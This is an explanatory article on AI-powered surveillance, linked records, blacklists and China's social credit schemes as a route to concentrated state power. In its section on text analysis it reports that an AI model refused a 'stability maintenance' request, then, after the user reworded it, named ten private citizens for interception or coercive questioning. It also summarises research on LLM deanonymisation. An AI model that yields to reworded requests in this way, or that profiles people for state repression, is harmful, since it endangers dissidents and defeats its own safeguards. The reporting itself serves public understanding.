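# AI-run surveillance and judgement of citizens as a route to concentrated power

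## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A state that wants to control its citizens has to watch them, keep files on them, decide who has broken a rule and penalise those people. This used to take many officials, but artificial intelligence can now do a growing share of the work. Some legal scholars and AI researchers argue that whoever controls AI systems that do this work could gain largely unchecked power over a population and might keep it for a very long time. The argument applies to democracies as well as dictatorships, and to the companies that supply the systems as well as the governments that buy them.

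Iran operates most of the sequence. Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public, and officers and vetted members of the public use a police phone app, Nazer, to report women who drive or ride unveiled. The user enters the place, time and number plate. The app then flags the vehicle, alerts the police and texts the registered owner a warning that she will lose the vehicle if she ignores the message. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes the app from a copy that investigators obtained. In May 2025, according to the Mission's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), the police texted one woman that they had identified her without a hijab for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to book her car into a police-designated car park for two weeks, or they would seize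 it.

It is uncertain how much of this work AI does. With Nazer, a person notices that a woman's head is uncovered, and software handles what follows. The investigators also cite reports that the authorities use AI to identify women on the street and in cars, but they have not confirmed these reports.

### The terms

*Monitoring* means collecting and interpreting information about what identified people do. The Nazer user who types in a number plate is monitoring, and so is a police force whose cameras match faces to names. A *record* is stored information about a person's past conduct that someone can use in later decisions about them. The Iranian police needed records to count to five. *Judgement* is the step at which an official or a program decides that what a person did, or seems likely to do, calls for a consequence. A *sanction* is the penalty or loss of access that follows, whether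 or not a court took part. Losing a car for two weeks is a sanction, and so is a travel ban. EUAA's *Electronic military register* (a page by the European Union's asylum agency) describes how Russian border officers stop a man from leaving the country if they find an electronic draft summons against his name.

These steps can happen separately. Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across their street cameras on 16 November 2026, and they plan to expand from about 5,000 cameras to 60,000 by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, an article for the state-run Global Times, reports the police's own assurances that they will keep personal data for at most six months and that officers will review whatever the software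 flags. If the police keep these promises, Hong Kong has large-scale monitoring, but the records are short-lived and people still make the judgements.

Here, *concentration of power* means a fall in the number of independent people or bodies whose cooperation or consent a decision needs. Suppose a ruler needs a police chief, a prosecutor, a judge and some constables to jail an opponent. Any of them can in principle refuse. If the ruler later needs only the police chief and a technician, power has become more concentrated, even if the ruler never jails anyone.

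This definition depends on the bodies being independent. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the Chinese Communist Party directly controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts, and that Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7 per cent. Three bodies under one party come close to counting as one, so automating a Chinese court concentrates power less than automating an independent court would, because the Chinese court has less independence to lose. Ryan and colleagues reach a compatible view by different reasoning. They think AI makes existing threats in Chinese justice more severe, but hesitate to call them new kinds of threat.

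### Who holds the controls

The controller of such a system may be a ruler, an agency or a supplier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries and finds that control over them is arranged very differently. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, the regional police bureau developed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data on residents and flags some of them as threats. The bureau controls the platform, and few outside bodies can veto what it does. In the United States, a private company, Flock Safety, supplies number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. The businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens who buy the cameras own the data, and police forces search it. No single person commands that network, which also makes it hard to regulate or dismantle.

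The Chinese company iFlyTek sells technology for surveillance, policing, prosecution, courts and prisons. Ryan and colleagues found that by October 2024 it had placed its language model in 89 judicial bodies, 28 of them courts. This doesn't give iFlyTek legal authority to jail anyone, and a government as strong as China's could presumably replace it with another contractor. But iFlyTek knows how its software ranks people, and whoever maintains such software could also change the ranking with hardly anyone outside noticing.

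### Six premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI makes it cheap to watch everyone. Cameras, phones and message services produce far more material than a police force can look through, and software can look through it.
2. The authorities can store conduct and join it up, so that a fare paid, a protest attended and a message sent all appear under one name.
3. Judgement and sanction can run without an official deciding each case.
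4. The controller then needs fewer people, and so has fewer people to persuade, pay or fear.
5. Opposition weakens, because opponents find it harder to meet, organise and stay out of prison.
6. The usual ways of removing the controller close: elections, courts, a revolt inside the elite, an uprising.

*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) sets out much of this argument briefly. Tokson, an American law professor, observes that a city can already monitor a large area without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of video. He expects a largely automated police force to need far fewer people than a traditional one, which would leave a commander with fewer officers to win over. At the extreme, one person could dominate an area with no human allies. Machines also do not refuse orders or leak documents, and opponents who know that software tracks their movements and meetings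 will struggle to organise a mass protest or a coup. The extreme case is a projection, and Tokson calls today's systems relatively primitive. Some of the police robots he describes in China only follow a wanted person until the police arrive, though others knock suspects over or fire a net at them.

Joining records up is mostly administrative work, and governments are already doing it. Meduza's *Russia moves to give security services near real-time access to citizens' travel* (2026) reports that Russian officials plan to give every trip an identifier that links all of a passenger's actions from booking to disembarking. The Moscow metro's face-recognition system, Sfera, started as a way to pay fares. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, police had used it to find and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests.

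Of the argument's premises, the one about judgement is furthest from present practice. China's Supreme People's Court has ordered every court to develop an AI system but insists that AI will play only an auxiliary part and never make the ruling. Software now does most online censorship, but Ryan and colleagues concluded from more than 100 job advertisements for censors that censorship still depends on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement. Software can nonetheless influence decisions that officials formally make. Ryan and colleagues also describe a case-handling system in Shanghai in which a prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison has to explain why and fill in an approval form. The prosecutor still decides, but leniency takes more work than agreeing with the model.

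Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole argument about a 26 per cent chance (0.8 to the sixth power). The numbers are only illustrative, but this is why good evidence for cheap surveillance is not enough to establish the conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that each step in any argument about AI catastrophe needs its own support. Surveillance can still do a lot of damage when only some of the premises hold, as in a country that has cheap monitoring, linked records and weak opposition but still changes its government at the next election.

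The most ambitious claims concern the closing premises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, treats state surveillance and automated governance as part of the risk of power concentration. It gives the example of a social credit system, which grades citizens on their conduct, and warns that such concentration may be nearly impossible to reverse. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run, partly because the technology spreads and a regime's enemies can use it too. It also argues that a regime rules its officials by threatening them, and nobody can threaten software. If the systems become autonomous and unpredictable, the ruler has replaced officials who might disobey with machines that might do the same, while the people those machines put out of work grow resentful. This objection has much less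 force if AI systems remain obedient.

### The separate claim about accountability

A further claim, which does not depend on the six premises, is that automated control leaves people harmed by decisions for which no one has to answer. According to Iranian media reports recounted by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, women in Iran have received notices of alleged offences, some of them at home on days when they had not gone out. The notices gave no time, place or evidence, so the women had nothing specific to deny.

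One powerful controller can produce this situation by refusing to answer, but it can also arise where power is widely spread. In the Flock network, Sania and colleagues found no clear division of responsibility between the company, the camera owners and the police, and officers often logged reasons for their searches that were too vague to be much use to auditors. Breaking up control, the natural remedy for concentrated power, can therefore make it harder to find anyone responsible.

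### The panopticon and the Stasi

Both halves of the worry are older than computers. In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published a plan for a prison he called the panopticon, with cells in a ring around an inspection tower and blinds that hid the inspector from the prisoners. Because they could never tell whether he was looking, they had to behave as though he always was, so one inspector could do the work of many. Bentham also wanted to let the public into the tower to keep watch on the inspector.

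The French philosopher Michel Foucault made Bentham's panopticon famous again in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He took it as a model of how power works in modern schools, barracks, hospitals and factories, where people who know they may be watched begin to police themselves. Sania and colleagues use his reading to explain chilling effects, in which people give up lawful conduct because they expect surveillance or punishment. Bentham relied on uncertainty because inspectors were scarce, whereas AI software could in principle watch every cell at once and keep a record. Uncertainty still helps the controller, though. For example, a warning text sent to a woman by mistake may deter her as much as a correct one.

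The Stasi, East Germany's secret police from 1950, shows what it took to watch a whole society by hand. By 1989, in a country of some 16 million people, it employed about 91,000 full-time staff and ran a network usually estimated at 170,000 to 190,000 informers, though some historians put that number a good deal lower. On the high figure, roughly one inhabitant in sixty worked for it as staff or informers. Its officers steamed open letters, tapped telephones, bugged flats and filed what colleagues, neighbours and friends told them. From the 1970s they often preferred a quieter method than arrest, called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). They spread rumours about a dissident, arranged failures at work and turned the members of a group against one another.

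The Stasi's surveillance depended on people, who get tired, miss things and sometimes keep quiet. It also failed to save the East German regime. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let a crowd of about 70,000 march past them. People who worry about AI surveillance fear a similar system that could read every letter without needing staff who are willing to keep reading.

### When the system works

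Three related subjects are easy to confuse with this one. Companies that profile people for advertising want to sell them things and do not normally take away their rights. A military coup, which AI could also help with, seizes power suddenly and by force, whereas whoever controls the surveillance here usually holds office already and gains power gradually. In scenarios where an AI system seizes power for itself, it acts against its operators, while here it obeys them.

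Because the system does what its operators intend, making it more reliable does not remove the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human misuse of AI from AI that pursues the wrong goals, and note that misuse may begin with a system "working exactly as intended". This may already be happening in Moscow. A Russian rights group says that when a man challenges his draft order in court, the enlistment office flags his data and the police use face recognition to find and detain him. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports that police detained one 19-year-old in the metro. If the group is right, the software identified him correctly, and the police detained him because he had challenged his draft order.

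Accurate surveillance can even give its controller more choice over whom to punish. Tokson notes that pervasive monitoring might give American police grounds to arrest almost anyone for something minor, such as speeding or jaywalking. The controller could then abuse this power through *selective enforcement*, arresting critics for real offences while ignoring the same offences by everyone else.

Ryan and colleagues argue that the harm typically comes from neglect in democracies, while in China the state engineers it. That is partly right, but the distinction is less clear than they suggest. Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practice to differ sharply between regimes, but found varying mixtures of them in regimes of all kinds. Their study cannot show how often such features lead to authoritarian results, because they looked for enabling features and left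 countervailing ones to later work. City officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems they studied, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, after a series of bias audits. Such audits check whether a system treats people wrongly because of who they are, so they might have found no problem with the software in the Moscow metro.

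## Monitoring: what AI adds to watching people

The argument's first premise is that AI makes it cheap to watch everyone. Watching involves two activities, which became cheap at different times. *Collection* means making a recording, such as filming a street or logging a phone call. *Attention* means looking at the recording and working out what it shows. Cameras and storage made collection cheap years ago, but an hour of video still took somebody about an hour to watch.

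In a 2019 report on video analytics, the software that interprets camera footage, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that collecting data had become very cheap while attention was still scarce and expensive (summarised in Hot Air's *AI is "awakening" surveillance cameras*, 2019). The ACLU has since added that nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing ever happens, which is most places. So police mostly opened recordings after a crime, or watched people they already suspected. Even the Stasi had to choose whose letters to open. Most people had privacy largely because nobody had time to look at them.

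### From a picture to an alert

Suppose six people visit the same flat three Sundays in a row. Software in a street camera *detects* people going in. It *identifies* them by comparing their faces with the photographs on their identity cards. The system then *links* each name to other information, such as which phones were in the building at the time, and *interprets* the pattern, which might be a prayer group or a card game. If the police have asked to be told about such patterns, the system sends them an *alert*.

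Software has been able to detect and identify for years. Language models make the most difference to interpretation, which usually needed a person until recently.

A mistake at an early step can pass through all the later ones. In April 2024 a Flock camera misread a number plate in Toledo, Ohio, and the system wrongly flagged Brandon Upchurch's truck as stolen. The alert reached police within minutes, as intended, and officers set a dog on Upchurch and arrested him. *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (Shahid, 2026) recounts that Upchurch lost his job and his home even though the authorities dropped the charges.

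### Cameras that take written questions

Face recognition turns a face into a set of numbers and looks for a close match among stored photographs. The police can use it to identify someone whose picture they already have, but not to work out what that person is doing. Older video analytics could recognise some objects and activities, but Stanley writes that they worked only for a narrow set of things that developers had laboriously trained them to recognise, and that they often performed poorly.

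The newer cameras use vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together and so can answer written questions about an image. Olcott (2026) reports in a Financial Times investigation, *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, that police with the latest products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. The previous system could search automatically only if the police already had a corresponding image. The new products also send alerts about erratic driving, crowds, unauthorised entry and people lingering by bridges, who may be suicidal.

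Face recognition is still useful alongside these models, because an officer could find the woman by her hat and then use her face to get her name. She doesn't need to have been under suspicion beforehand, which is a big change from the older network. Minxin Pei, a scholar of Chinese surveillance, told Olcott that the old system was reactive and bad at working out the intentions of people the police were not already watching.

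It is less clear how well the models work. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 950 surveillance videos of crimes and other incidents, about 34 hours in all, by asking a yes-or-no question about one frame per second. The most reliable model cut the time a person would need for review by more than 85 per cent. But it flagged something in only about two thirds of the videos, although every video had a label such as "robbery" or "arson". Some of the incidents happen partly off camera, and the models were small by the standards of 2026, so better ones may miss less. Two of the study's authors work for an Italian security company. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the models often fail to recognise crime because they learned mostly from safer, more ordinary scenes.

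Missing a third of incidents would be a serious fault in a system for stopping bombs, but it matters much less to a police force that used to look at almost none of its footage.

### China's upgrade

Local police forces across China are now buying this kind of equipment. In 2024, after a series of violent street attacks, the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told them to upgrade and move towards predicting crime. Olcott examined more than a dozen procurement documents and found that the sums were modest. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of cameras, installed in the mid-2010s, at Rmb300 billion (about $44 billion). Budgets in 12 of the new tenders ranged from just under Rmb1 million to about Rmb10 million per district (roughly $145,000 to $1.45 million). One town in Sichuan set aside Rmb900,000 for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or about Rmb5,100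 a camera.

China has roughly 2,800 county-level districts. If each spent Rmb10 million, the total would be Rmb28 billion, less than a tenth of what the first generation cost. Twelve tenders are a weak basis for a national estimate, and one person familiar with Hikvision's business expects spending to rise quickly. But the low figures make sense if the police are mainly paying for AI to watch footage from cameras they already own. Some forces keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that gather the video, a change that people on the street would not notice.

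A sceptic can reply that Chinese officials and their suppliers have always claimed more than they had installed, and there is good evidence for this. Olcott describes a network held back by ageing hardware, fragmented software and limited AI, with cameras worn by years of heat and humidity. A Hikvision salesperson said the new models can cost up to three times as much as the old ones and some local authorities are reluctant to replace everything. Others have paid late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision pulled out of five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge of the matter said payment problems had triggered the decision.

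An earlier ChinaFile analysis of some 76,000 government procurement notices found that China's cameras were at best partly coordinated and that their effectiveness was uncertain. Adoption is also uneven. Yeung notes in *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, a CNN article on the study by Ryan and colleagues, that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai are trying things that rural provinces can't yet do. The tenders show only what the police ordered, and the claim that the new search tools save a lot of time comes from people in the industry.

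The sceptic is right about the present, and no single machine watches 1.4 billion people. The objection is weaker as a forecast, because a district that can't afford new cameras may still be able to afford a new server. Patchy coverage can also be enough for political purposes. Industry insiders told Olcott that the first installations were concentrated in crowded city areas, including around government buildings and military sites. A government worried about protest would probably start there too.

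### From scattered posts to a file on a person

Language models do for text what the new cameras do for video. The most detailed evidence that states use them this way comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes accounts it banned.

One group of accounts, which Anthropic believes is linked to an operation aligned with the Chinese government, compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of the Falun Gong movement. The operator gave Claude material in several languages, and Claude turned it into Chinese-language files on a standard template, with sections for the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and anything that could serve as leverage. Anthropic says this unit once consisted of many teams of analysts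 and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. The case study doesn't give the unit's earlier headcount, so it's hard to tell how much labour the software saved.

A second Chinese operation targeted Uyghurs in Syria. Its operator, who spoke no Arabic, collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause, and people who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Without Claude, someone would have had to read many messages in a foreign language to guess who might be open to recruitment, because those people may never have said so. Anthropic's best guess, held with low confidence, is that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

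The report describes similar cases elsewhere. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can write a file on the user of any phone number.

Claude refused some requests, including one for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. But the user reworded that request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for interception, coercive questioning or close monitoring. The Mali platform runs on the customer's own computers with other models, so banning the consultant didn't stop it.

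These findings call for caution because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, it saw what people typed into its product but often not what they did next, and outsiders can't check most of its attributions. It has also taken a position in the politics of the subject. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* mentions an Anthropic policy paper which warned that China could greatly expand AI surveillance by 2028 if it keeps closing the gap in computing power. Still, Anthropic is reporting the misuse of its own product and admits that its safeguards sometimes failed, which isn't flattering. OpenAI has similarly disclosed that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the group Human Rights in China.

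A file is more useful to the police if it has a real name on it, but many people write online under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the identifying details, an AI agent with web search named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set the system cautiously enough that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method.

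The gap is smaller on data that suited the older methods. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a well-known set of anonymous film ratings from Netflix. When given the least information, the agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical method.

These rates probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not very worried about anonymity. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with a public presence online, and the best models named 47 to 48 per cent of them. But when they went through 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 per cent. In an earlier study of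 the same collection, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) concentrated on scientists, who are easy to find because they publish what they do, and linked six of 24 interviews to particular published works.

The risk of being identified depends a lot on how much a person has put online. Lermen and colleagues found this when they tried to match two halves of the same person's activity among film fans on Reddit. With 90 per cent of their proposed matches correct, they matched 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Removing names from a text gives only limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, and at least one model could still identify 85.3 per cent of the interviews.

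A government that can order a phone company or a website to hand over a user's name doesn't need re-identification. The technique is more useful against people who are abroad or on foreign platforms, and most of the operators in Anthropic's report were watching such people.

### Number plates in the United States

Flock's cameras scan about 20 billion vehicles a month, according to Shahid. Coin Center's *Flock is different* argues that data sharing among thousands of police agencies makes local forces part of something close to a national surveillance effort. For a long time, the system mainly let officers look up where a car had been if they already had its plate number.

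Flock has since added tools for finding cars nobody had asked about. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, describes a search for vehicles often recorded together, which amounts to a search for people who associate with each other. Another feature alerts police when "suspect vehicles" appear in several states. Stanley takes this to mean that software decides which vehicles are suspect. Flock's announcement could also mean cars the police already suspected, but Stanley is right that outsiders can't check, because the company doesn't have to disclose how the feature works.

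US Customs and Border Protection uses AI to search number-plate data for driving patterns the agency considers suspicious, and officers have stopped, searched and sometimes arrested people as a result. Laperruque (2026), in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*, points out that taking a back road or driving at odd hours could count as suspicious. He also reports that police regularly use FreeForm, a text search tool, to look for people in Flock's footage, and that officers have used it to find vehicles with Trump flags and bumper stickers.

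Live Science's *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities* reports that the few peer-reviewed studies of number-plate cameras find little evidence that the cameras reduce violent crime, though they seem to help solve some crimes, such as car thefts.

Americans have been able to push back in a way that people in China can't. After reports that dozens of officers had used the system to stalk partners and acquaintances, Flock announced reforms in August 2026. *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that scores of towns have cancelled or suspended their contracts. It describes a cut in the default storage period from 30 days to seven as the most important reform. The cut limits the data held much more than the ability to analyse it. Laperruque argues that it would have no effect on the border agency's kind of analysis, since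 software can assess a car as it drives past. Shorter storage should at least make it harder to spot habits that take weeks to show.

### The price of reading everything

A rough calculation shows how much human labour AI can save in monitoring a population. In a country of 16 million people, about the size of East Germany, a government that wanted to read 10,000 words a day per person, including messages, emails and call transcripts, would have to read 160 billion words a day. At 250 words a minute, one person's words would take 40 minutes to read. The government would need about 1.3 million people reading eight hours a day, every day of the year, which is roughly 15 times the Stasi's full-time staff.

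Companies that sell language models charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Three English words make about four tokens, and many other languages need more. At an assumed 20 cents per million tokens, which is within the range that small commercial models have sold for, reading 160 billion words would cost about $43,000 a day, or $15.6 million a year. Having the model also write a 100-word summary of each person's day, at an assumed dollar per million tokens, would bring the total to about $16.4 million a year, or roughly a dollar per citizen. The same money would pay about 550 employees at $30,000 a year each. A model ten times as expensive would still cost less than 6,000 of those salaries.

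The comparison flatters the software, because the Stasi's staff did much more than read. The sum also leaves out several large costs.

A government has to obtain people's messages before AI can analyze them. Many messaging services encrypt messages so that even the company carrying them can't read them, so a government would have to break into phones or force companies to change their products.

Video is far more expensive to analyse than text. If a model needs 300 tokens to process an image and checks one frame per second, a single camera costs about $1,900 a year at the same price per token. China may have as many as 600 million cameras, or about three for every seven people. At that density, a country of 16 million would have nearly seven million cameras and would pay about $13 billion a year to monitor them all this way. This helps explain why manufacturers now put specialised chips in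 cameras, and why a sensible system would run its expensive model only on frames that a simpler program had picked out.

Somebody also has to check the results. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the sought trait whom a system flags anyway. If that rate were only one in a thousand per day, the software would wrongly flag about 16,000 people every day. If an officer can check 20 cases in a shift, the government would need 800 officers on duty each day just to clear the mistakes, and their salaries would cost more than all the reading. At a rate of one in a hundred, it would need 8,000. The government could save this money by not checking, but then many more people would have an experience like Upchurch's.

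Acting on the correct alerts takes still more staff, since someone has to question, follow or arrest the people concerned.

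## Records of past conduct: files, blacklists and scores

The argument's second premise is that the authorities can store records of what each person does and link them under that person's name. Unless somebody keeps it, a camera alert is useful for only a few minutes. Authorities have kept such records on paper for centuries, and much of what follows involves databases and simple rules more than AI.

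### Four ways to use the past

Suppose a shopkeeper owes a supplier money and ignores a court order to pay. The court's papers on the case are records, and a *file* is a collection of records about one person. An official with the shopkeeper's file can search it for something to use against her, but has to read it and decide what it means.

A *blacklist* is a list of people or firms who lose specified rights or services because of a recorded act. Once the court has put the shopkeeper on one, a ticket clerk can refuse her a seat without knowing anything about the debt. A *score* is a number or grade that sums up many records about one person. An official can use scores to rank the shopkeeper against a man who drove drunk, and to take a right or service away from everyone below a certain grade. If the official later raises the cut-off, thousands more people may lose it too, even though they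 have done nothing new.

A *risk prediction* is an estimate of what a person will do. Software might estimate that the shopkeeper will default on her next loan, because her business resembles others that failed. She can use a receipt to challenge an error in the court's record, but if lenders refuse her the loan, she can't show that she would have repaid it.

Democracies use all four. In Britain, a driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years usually loses their licence for at least six months. The points are a score with a published tariff, and a court can hear the driver's side. A criminal record is part of a file, and it works as a blacklist where the law bars people with certain convictions from certain jobs. A bank credit score fits two of the definitions, because lenders build it from records of past borrowing and use it to predict whether someone will repay.

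A ban from a ride-hailing app is a blacklist entry that normally excludes a person from only one company. It excludes them from more if companies share their bans, as Uber and Lyft have done since 2021 for American drivers they removed over the most serious assaults. Few people would object to that example, but a government's list works the same way. A blacklist becomes more dangerous as more organisations enforce it and as it becomes harder to get off.

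### Lasting, joining and reuse

Because records last, whoever holds them can wait to use them. An official who learns that a businessman underpaid his taxes can do nothing for years, then open a case when the businessman starts funding an opposition party. This makes selective enforcement much easier. Records can also outlast the people who made them. The Stasi left behind about 111 kilometres of files, and since 1992 the people it watched have been able to read their own files.

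Organisations can also join records together. *Rule of Trust* (2018), a law article on China's social credit system, divides this into four mechanisms: gathering information, sharing it, labelling people and imposing joint sanctions. For example, a court records an unpaid debt, shares the record with the railways, an airline and a land registry, and labels the debtor untrustworthy. Each of those organisations then refuses the debtor a service. Before organisations shared records, someone in trouble with one could still deal normally with the rest.

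Finally, people can use records for something other than their original purpose. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register that included people's religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews. The officials who compiled it had no such plan, but that gave no protection once somebody else controlled the register. In a milder modern case, police in Moscow came to use the face recognition in the metro's payment system to detain protesters.

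AI's main contribution here is linking records. Two agencies may spell a name differently or hold important facts in handwritten notes. Software that can read those notes and match the names makes old files more useful without anyone collecting new information.

### Chinese social credit

China has no national score for each citizen, although many people outside the country think it does. They believe the score falls when people jaywalk or criticise the Communist Party, and that it determines what they can buy. The German research institute MERICS, in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, describes social credit as a "system of systems". It includes financial credit records, blacklists run by courts and government agencies, and point schemes run by some cities. Commercial scores such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit, which people join voluntarily, added to the confusion.

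The financial records are the part most familiar to Western readers. The central bank's system held basic information on 990 million people by 2019, and banks consult it before they lend. A late payment normally stays on a borrower's report for five years after the borrower pays the overdue amount, according to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

The court blacklist has the harshest everyday effects. The Supreme People's Court set it up in 2013 for people and companies that defy court rulings, most often by not paying a debt. Cao (2026) explains in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, an article for the state-run China Daily, that the court publishes debtors' names and partly hidden identity numbers to shame them into paying. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, stay in starred hotels or send their children to expensive private schools.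 Other agencies keep lists for offences such as serious tax evasion.

The number of people on the court's list fell by 5.2 per cent in 2025, after a first fall in 2024, according to *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the national legislature. The court gave no total. The Financial Times put the list at 8.54 million people in late 2023, so it would now be about 8 million or slightly fewer, which is less than 1 per cent of Chinese adults.

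People on the blacklist face real penalties, and not all of them are cheats. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case in 2015 and later found that he couldn't buy a plane ticket. The list recorded that he had failed to comply with a ruling, so he faced the same penalties as someone who had hidden money from creditors. A government that can get the ruling it wants from a court can use the same list to punish its critics.

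Some debtors also evade the restrictions. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu who bought tickets he was banned from buying, made 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court eventually convicted him of refusing to comply with its verdict, one of 4,461 such convictions in 2025.

#### Getting off the list

A debtor gets off the court's list mainly by obeying the ruling. Under rules from 2017, the court should delete the name within three working days once the debtor has paid in full or carried out a settlement, or if the creditor asks for the deletion. In its 2026 report, the Supreme People's Court describes grace periods for debtors who are willing to pay and may be able to, and says that courts do not list people who really have no assets. The list was always meant for people who could pay but wouldn't, so this statement suggests that some courts had been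 listing people who couldn't. Leaving the list may not end the travel ban, because courts can restrict a debtor's spending under a separate order.

In March 2025 the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued 23 measures to standardise the rest of the system and share its data more widely. A State Council plan later that year sorted other public records of misconduct by seriousness. Official websites would normally leave out minor breaches, display ordinary ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. Detailed rules on this "credit repair" took effect in April 2026.

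The central bank offered its own one-off amnesty. It agreed to hide late payments of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower paid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers didn't have to apply.

These changes make the system fairer to debtors, but they also make records easier to join, because agencies can share standardised lists far more easily than varied local ones. In 2025 the courts opened a single online platform for tracing debtors' assets, and they now work with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation regulator. The platform can help people collect unpaid judgments by finding hidden money quickly, but it would also be very useful against a political opponent. The new time limits on what websites display do not require officials to destroy the records they hold.

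### One city's 389 rules

Local point schemes come closest to the popular picture of China's social credit system. For *Trusting by Numbers* (2024), a paper in Critical Sociology, Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied the written rules of a city of a million people, which they call "Meritown", and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. News reports often miscite this research as a 2025 Stanford study. Stanford's SCCEI published a summary of it, *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*.

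Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, a grade of A. The 2019 rulebook has 389 rules, of which 124 reward conduct and 265 punish it. Banks, the traffic police and other agencies supply some of the data, and neighbourhood staff report everyday matters such as how people put out their rubbish. Grades run from AAA, which brings perks such as a discount on heating, down to D, which brings police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

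About two thirds of the punishable acts were already offences under existing law. For the remaining third, the city penalises people for things the law allows. Petitioning, or taking a complaint to a government office, is legal in China, but local officials dislike it because it makes them look bad to their superiors. It accounts for 67 per cent of the political offences in the rulebook. Political offences are the largest group among the 71 "severe" acts that immediately lower a person's grade.

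The point system also treats very different acts as equal. A resident who abuses a family member loses 50 points and can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. The European Union's ban on some kinds of social scoring partly targets this practice of judging people in one area of life by their conduct in another. During the pandemic, officials quickly added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control, while a national law would have taken much longer to change.

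According to the summary, rural residents face 28 per cent of the penalties, compared with 12 per cent for urban residents, and get 6 per cent of the chances to earn rewards, compared with 48 per cent. The city scores its own employees most closely, down to whether they play cards at work, and they must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion.

Meritown is unusual. Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have schemes of this kind, and Meritown's covers a wider range of behaviour than any other. Central government has also objected to some of what the scheme does. In 2019, officials in Beijing said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them, and central government later issued guidance telling cities to keep petitioning out of credit records. It is unclear how far Meritown has complied.

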